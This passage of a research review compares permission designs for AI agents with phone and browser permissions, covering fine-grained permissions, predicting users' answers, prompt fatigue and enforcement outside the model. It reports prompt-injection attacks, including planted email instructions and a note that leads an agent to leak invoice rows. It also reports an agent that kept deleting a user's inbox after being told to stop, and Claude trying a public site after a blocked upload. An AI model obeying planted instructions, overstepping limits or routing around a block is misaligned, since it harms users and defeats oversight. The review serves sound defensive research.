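Real standing rules have another weakness, which Yan measured separately. Assistants act through tools whose technical names may not make their consequences clear, so enforcing a rule requires a way to identify the tools that spend money or delete things. Yan had a language model identify them from the tools' descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, this method failed to block 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model had assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. A tool's developer could also write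 a misleading description, which Yan did not test.

### Narrower permissions

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to broad rules. Of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 try to reduce the work for users, 11 define permissions with mathematical precision, and 12 enforce them without leaving the decision to a model, but none does all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which is one area where the commercial products do better.

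*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes permissions that let a user grant access to part of an account. Each permission combines a resource with an action. In a calendar, the resource could be a year, a month or a single day, and the action could be reading events, creating them, or changing and deleting them. Permission for a month covers all the days in it.

When the assistant calls the calendar, AC4A intercepts the call and uses the calendar's own code to determine which permissions the call needs. If the user hasn't granted all of them, AC4A blocks the call and shows the user which are missing.

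Suppose a user wants a dinner with friends in July 2026 and lets the assistant read July and create events in July:

| What the assistant tries | What AC4A does |
|---|---|
| Reads all events in July | Allows it |
| Adds a dinner on July 18 | Allows it |
| Reads July and August together | Refuses, because permission for August is missing |
| Deletes a dentist's appointment to make room | Refuses, because the user did not allow deletion |

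With an ordinary calendar connector, an assistant that can add a dinner may also be able to delete an appointment. AC4A blocks the deletion without evaluating whether it would be a good idea.

AC4A can also cover websites, by hiding parts of a page from a browser agent. Someone has to write a file for each site, linking parts of its pages to permissions, and any part the file leaves out stays visible. This reverses the principle of denying access by default. Sharma and Grossman defend it as practical because most of a page, such as its headings and menus, is harmless. However, a redesign could expose something private until someone updates the file.

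In the calendar example, the limit on access also depends on the app's developer. If the calendar's code reports that a call needs only July when it returns events from August, AC4A will allow the call. An assistant that can read only July can also infer something about August from an appointment marked "weekly".

Narrow permissions make revocation more complicated. If a user has granted access to October and later to the whole year, revoking the October permission changes nothing, because the yearly permission still covers that month. Sharma and Grossman leave users to manage such overlaps.

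Most people won't want to build permissions from menus of years and months. AC4A can have a language model turn a sentence like "let it see my calendar for July" into a permission, which the user checks before it takes effect. In AC4A's most permissive mode, the model identifies the missing permission and grants it without asking. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a record of what happened. It is suitable for experiments, but a user tired of approving requests might well leave it on, just as coding-agent users switch off their prompts.

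### Predicting the answer

If users don't want to write rules, software could learn their preferences from earlier answers, as researchers had tried on phones. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants saw requests such as booking a flight, along with the data the assistant would share with a travel site or another tool. For each item, they could choose to share it always, share it once, refuse once or refuse permanently.

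People were poor at spotting unnecessary requests. They agreed to share unneeded data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task required it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it didn't. A system that learns from these answers will therefore learn some of their mistakes along with their preferences.

The prediction system gave a language model a person's earlier answers, along with details such as their age and how much they trusted AI. A second model looked for people who had answered similarly and passed its most confident predictions to the language model.

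The combined system was right 85.1% of the time. In the test, 69% of the answers were permissions to share, so a system that always shared would have been right that often, but it would also have shared everything people wanted to keep private. With no earlier answers from the person, the researchers' system was right 66.9% of the time. Earlier answers about one to four tasks raised this to 77.7%.

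Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy for predictions the system was confident about. Those made up only 25.9% of the requests. The table shows what each approach would mean for 100 requests like those in the test:

| | Predict every answer | Predict only confident cases |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the system decides | 100 | 26 |
| Wrong decisions | 15 | 1 or 2 |
| Requests left for the user | 0 | 74 |

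In about five of the 15 errors in the first column, the assistant would share data the person wanted to withhold, and in the other ten it would withhold data they were willing to share. The second column is much safer but spares the user only a quarter of the prompts, so an assistant that asks about 20 things a day would still ask about 15.

Both figures also cover only the easier cases, because the researchers tested the system only on answers of "always" or "never" from the 181 participants who had given enough of them. Across the whole study, people chose "always" or "never" for only about 45% of the necessary data they were asked about. Otherwise they preferred to decide again later, as most of Yan's participants did. The study doesn't show how well the system would predict these one-time decisions, which probably depend more on the circumstances.

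The system was least accurate for some of the most sensitive data. It was right 59% of the time about payment details and 71% of the time about driver's license numbers. It usually erred toward refusal, so an assistant that relied on it might fail to pay for a flight the user wanted, which is annoying but seldom dangerous. For social apps, it erred toward approval and allowed 23% of the requests that people would have refused.

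As on phones, the people whose answers varied were the hardest to predict. The system was right 49% of the time about one participant, who was willing to share data about travel and health but not about shopping or finances. Its accuracy averaged 70% for the fifth of users it predicted worst and 98% for the fifth it predicted best. Wu and colleagues suggest setting a stricter confidence threshold for particular users or subjects and letting the person decide the uncertain requests. The assistant would then ask more questions of users who are more selective about what they share.

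## What the cases share and where agents differ

The ten cases left the decision to different parties at different moments, and different people paid for the result:

| Case | Who decided, and when | How finely | What refusal did | How access changed | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android install-time permissions | The user, at installation | One list for the whole app | The app did not install | Popular apps added permissions far more often than they dropped them | Users, through needless exposure |
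| Browser extensions | The user, at installation, with controls afterward | By browser function and by site, often every site | The extension did not install, or waited for a click | About half asked for more than they used | Users, through exposure, and ad blockers under Manifest V3 |
| Runtime prompts | The user, at first use | By sensor or type of data | The app usually ran without the feature | Users refused about one request in six | Users, in small inconveniences, and developers, in extra work |
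| App Tracking Transparency | The user, when the app asked | One answer per app | The app lost the advertising identifier but had to keep working | The trackable share of US iPhone users fell from 72.6% to 17.9% | Meta and sellers that relied on it |
| Google Play's limits | Google, before publication | By permission and purpose | The app lost a feature or left the store | Apps with access to texts and call logs fell by 98% | Specialized apps and their users |
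| Scoped storage | Google set the limits, and users selected files | By file, folder or media type | The app could not open the file | Opportunities for tampering fell by 54% and 72% on two phones | Sync and backup tools |
| Automatic removal | The phone, after about 90 days without use | All of an app's runtime permissions | The app had to ask again | Android reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in two weeks of 2021 | Apps that work unopened, such as safety alerts |
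| Indicators and dashboards | Nobody beforehand, though users could object afterward | By sensor or type of data | Nothing, until the user revoked a permission | Some famous apps stopped reading the clipboard | Users who missed the signal |
| Coding agents | The developer or an automatic reviewer, before an action | By edit or command | The agent tried another way or asked | Users approved 97% of prompts | Developers, in interruptions and damaged files |
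| Consumer assistants | The user, on connecting an account and sometimes before an action | By kind of action | The action did not run | Connectors gained the power to send and edit as well as search | Users, some of whose settings misled them |

The measures of how access changed are too different to rank the cases. Four patterns do recur, each with exceptions.

### Patterns and their exceptions

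Developers request more access when asking takes no effort. Popular Android apps added permissions nearly five times as often as they dropped them. After Google demanded a written justification for access to texts and call logs, almost all the apps with that access gave it up or lost it. Google also rejected some requests outright, so the added effort explains only part of the drop.

Deterring developers from requesting permissions can backfire. In Chrome, developers who fear losing users over a later request may ask for everything at the start. Many of the unnecessary requests on Android came from confusing documentation, which stronger deterrents would not have fixed.

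Prompts become less effective with repetition, at least when people see dozens of them. Anthropic's testers blocked a much smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. In the 2014 experiment with daily privacy notices, people responded half as often when the same kind of notice came back. But phone users who made about 21 permission decisions in a month still responded differently to microphone and storage requests. In Yan's experiment, people who answered all 18 prompts blocked more overreach than those who wrote rules and answered about 11. None of these studies varied only the number of prompts, so nobody knows how many are too many.

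Users usually lose less from a narrow replacement than from a ban. People who confirm a phone number through Google's SMS Retriever lose nothing, while Cerberus users lost their text commands because Google had no narrower tool to offer. But users still lose any function that the replacement's designers didn't provide for. The rules that replaced ad blockers' own code could not do everything that code had done, and Android's folder picker could not open the downloads folder.

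The losses from restricting access fall mostly on specialized apps and businesses. Tasker, Syncthing, Nextcloud and sellers that depended on Meta had more to lose than someone who attaches a photo to a message. This pattern may look stronger than it is, because reporters notice a broken app more readily than a few seconds lost by millions of people. But where platforms left access broad, as with early Android and browser extensions, ordinary users carried the risk instead.

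Agents don't fit this last pattern well. When iPhone users refused tracking, someone else lost the money. A developer who restricts a coding agent loses time to every permission prompt, and so has an immediate reason to remove the restriction. If removing it turns out to be a mistake, the developer also loses the files.

### Why 13.6% in one experiment and 59.6% in another

The experiments by Anthropic and Yan both measured how often people stop an agent from doing something it shouldn't. The results are 46 percentage points apart, and the experiments differed in almost everything:

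| | Coding experiment (Anthropic) | Assistant experiment (Yan) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Their job | Taking part in a coding study | Supervising an assistant |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain description, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" |
| Earlier prompts | More than 50 in some sessions | 17 at most |
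| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 |
| What counted as bad | A clearly dangerous command | An action outside the assigned task |
| Share blocked | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The number of earlier prompts explains little of the 46-point gap. Yan's participants never saw more than 18 prompts, so the fair comparison is with the 17% that Anthropic's testers blocked early in their sessions. That comparison narrows the gap by only about three points. The testers may have arrived with habits from years of clicking through prompts, but the experiment did not measure that.

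The definition of a bad action doesn't explain the gap either. Some of the actions Yan counted as overreach were debatable, and people had good reason to approve them. For example, only four of the 34 people blocked the call to the airport to confirm a flight, and leaving out that action widens the gap. Clearly dangerous commands should have been easier to reject, provided the testers understood them.

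The type of action strongly affects approval. Nearly all of the 34 people approved the airport call, but 27 of them refused a public post about their travels. Approval of the two actions differed by 68 percentage points, even though they were described in the same style. An average approval rate therefore depends heavily on which actions the researcher chooses. This result doesn't show how Yan's participants would have judged a shell command.

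A third experiment gives better evidence about what the prompt displays. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review an agent's requests. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions, and saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests blocked | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
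|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as the file and recipient | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the steps behind it | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Blocking rose by 31 points from the barest prompt to the best one. Most of the gain came from adding facts. The last step only reorganized those facts, and it may have had no effect, because the uncertainty around its eight-point difference includes zero. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Still, the experiment supports the idea that people are poorly equipped to judge a command when the prompt shows nothing else.

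Presentation probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since even people shown the short description blocked 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The frequency of bad requests probably mattered too. They made up half of the decisions for Hossain's volunteers and roughly 38% for Yan's participants, while Anthropic's testers saw only one among what might have been dozens of routine commands. People who have just refused a request have reason to examine the next one. Both smaller experiments also asked people to review an agent, which encourages them to look for problems.

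No experiment varied either of these conditions, so their influence is inferred. If it is large, the two higher blocking rates overstate how well people would do in daily use, where most requests are harmless. Nobody gave professional testers and other people the same prompts, so the difference between those groups is also untested.

### How an agent differs from an app

An app's developer knows roughly what the app will do and can list its permissions beforehand. An agent works out its steps after it receives a task, and one step may reveal the need for another. Wu and colleagues argue that install-time permissions therefore don't work for agents, because someone would have to know in advance what access is needed. They also reject ordinary runtime prompts. These suit phones because an app asks for only a few resources, but an agent may need several pieces of personal data for one request,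 and stopping to ask for each would undo the automation that people wanted.

Phone users in the largest field study averaged less than one permission decision a day, while some coding-agent users face hundreds of prompts in a session, according to Zhong and colleagues. Better prompts make that volume harder to sustain. People took 33 seconds with the best prompt in Hossain's experiment, and at that rate 100 prompts would take 55 minutes.

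Wu and colleagues still see a use for install-time permission when a user first signs an agent in to an account. For other permissions, they conclude that software must predict users' answers and decide for them. Their argument shows that prompts alone aren't enough, but not that prediction should replace them. OpenAI's sandbox, for example, let most Codex actions run without any prediction of what the user wanted. Predictions also depend on earlier answers, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

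An agent can also obey the wrong person. An attacker who wants to misuse an honest app's permissions has to change its code or find a flaw in it, but a sentence in an email may be enough to misuse an agent's. In tests Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic, planted instructions succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Anthropic paid for this test of a competitor's model, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon afterward. Even so, a phone user deciding on a permission has to judge one developer, while a user who connects an agent to a mailbox also relies on the agent to resist planted instructions from any stranger who writes to them.

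Agents combine information across accounts and steps, so a series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden result. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to email that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the use of email, and the file's name looks ordinary, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction. Phone permissions also don't control what happens to data after an app receives it, but an agent with several connectors can combine permitted actions in this way for each new task.

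An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying another way to finish the task. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic reviewer stopped it. App developers sometimes use workarounds too, as when some built a shared identifier into their iPhone apps to replace the one Apple had withheld. But they had to program it in advance, where researchers could find it. An agent can improvise, so forbidding a result gives more protection than forbidding one method of reaching it.

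### Treating agents like operating systems

Yan cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was a request to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues argued for solving this problem in agents the way operating systems do. An operating system's security doesn't depend on users behaving safely, because someone may trick them into running a harmful program. Instead, the kernel checks what each program tries to do and blocks anything that breaks the rules. In their analogy, the language model is the untrusted user, and its tools are the services that programs request from the kernel. The software that runs the model acts as the kernel, and the limits it enforces should hold even when an attacker controls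 everything the model writes.

The researchers tested how far existing agents were from this by trying 16 attacks on four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, the most popular of the four. Eleven succeeded against NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, and seven each against IronClaw and Nanobot, although a few of the attacks did not apply to those two. NemoClaw's sandbox stopped four of the five attacks designed to test sandboxing, including the theft of stored credentials. All four agents gave one user another user's secrets and followed an attacker's orders to send messages to outsiders.

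These results support enforcement outside the model, which is also what made phone sandboxes effective. The analogy has weaknesses, some of which the researchers acknowledge:

- Processors can mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run it as a program. Language models have no reliable equivalent, so the software around the model can limit the damage from a misleading email but can't ensure that the model ignores it.
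- A kernel can check whether a program may send a file, but it doesn't know whether the user wanted this file sent.
- Permissions for an agent's tools still need someone to approve them, which brings back fatigue and overly broad grants.
- Protection with gaps may fail completely. If an agent can't reach a website through its browser tool but can run any command, it can reach the website that way.

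The model also mattered more than the analogy implies. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open model. When the researchers repeated the 16 OpenClaw attacks with GPT-5.5, only five worked without changes. They put little effort into adapting the attacks, so a determined attacker would probably have done better. A resistant model is a useful second defense, but the five successes are reason enough not to rely on it alone.

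Tracking where data came from, another technique from operating-system research, can partly solve the problem of wanted and unwanted files. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new file. Before the agent acts, the monitor checks this record against the user's restrictions, so it can detect that the auditor's attachment contains invoice rows. It detected 89.2% of 120 attempted violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe actions that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. The method requires the user to have stated the restriction, but Yan's participants seldom committed to firm rules in advance.

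### A design for email, calendar and travel

Suppose someone wants an assistant to sort their inbox, keep their calendar up to date and arrange a trip. The table lists a proposed control for each kind of access. Each control is based on an earlier case, but applying it to an assistant is an inference, and the last column lists the conditions it would need to work.

| Access | Control | Case behind it | What is inference |
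|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting new mail | Standing rule: senders and subject lines only | SmarPer, in which people often chose to give apps partial data | Subject lines are enough for sorting |
| Reading trip confirmations and invitations | Picker, with a search run by the mail service | Android's photo picker | People will find selecting messages quick enough |
| Watching for flight changes | Standing rule: messages from the airline | Google's SMS Retriever | The mail service can reliably identify the airline |
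| Adding or correcting calendar events | Standing rule: allow, with an undo button | YoloFS, which let users reject a coding agent's changes | Calendar changes are as reversible as file edits |
| Contacting other people | Prompt that shows the recipient, the content and the source of any attachment | Google's replacement for sending texts, in which the app writes a draft and the user sends it | People will read these prompts when bad requests are rare |
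| Spending money | Prompt that shows the amount and recipient | Runtime prompts, which people answered selectively | They will be as selective about payments |
| Deleting permanently | Ban, with a trash folder instead | Coding agents that destroyed files | The trash folder keeps items long enough |
| Bank records, messages in other apps and public posts | Ban | Google Play's test of whether an app's main purpose needs the access | Arranging a trip does not need them |
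| All access for the trip | Expiry date one week after the return | Android's automatic removal of permissions | The end of the trip is a good sign that the need has ended |

Android's 90-day rule would never revoke access from an assistant that checks for flight changes every night, because the assistant never looks unused. The expiry date is instead based on the end of the trip, which the user already knows. If the assistant needs access again for another trip, the user will be there to grant it.

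Software outside the model would have to enforce the bans across every tool the assistant has. If a ban on reading bank records covered a connector but not the bank's website, it would leave the same gap that Michael and Roesner found in ChatGPT, whose agent mode reached Gmail through a browser without asking.

Yan's simulated day allows a rough test. The design would handle its 18 actions as follows:

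- The user would select the trip confirmations and the dinner invitation in one step.
- Six actions would run without a question, such as adding the trip to the calendar and moving a duplicate itinerary to the trash.
- Seven would trigger prompts. Four of these are messages and a ride that the tasks required, and the others are the airport call, travel insurance and the lounge pass.
- The bans would stop four actions, all of them overreach.

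The design requires seven prompts and one selection, compared with 18 prompts for the people who had to allow or deny every action. If users approved the three remaining overreach actions as often as those people did, about 1.6 would run, and the design would block 78% of the overreach instead of 60%. Yan's participants who wrote their own rules approved such requests more often, and at their rates the design would block 68%.

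Both estimates favor the bans because they are based on a day when no task needed bank records or private messages. On another day, the user might want the assistant to check whether a hotel had refunded a deposit. A strict ban would prevent this, and the user might then remove the ban permanently. A picker that shares only the relevant bank transaction would let the assistant check the refund while the ban stays in place.
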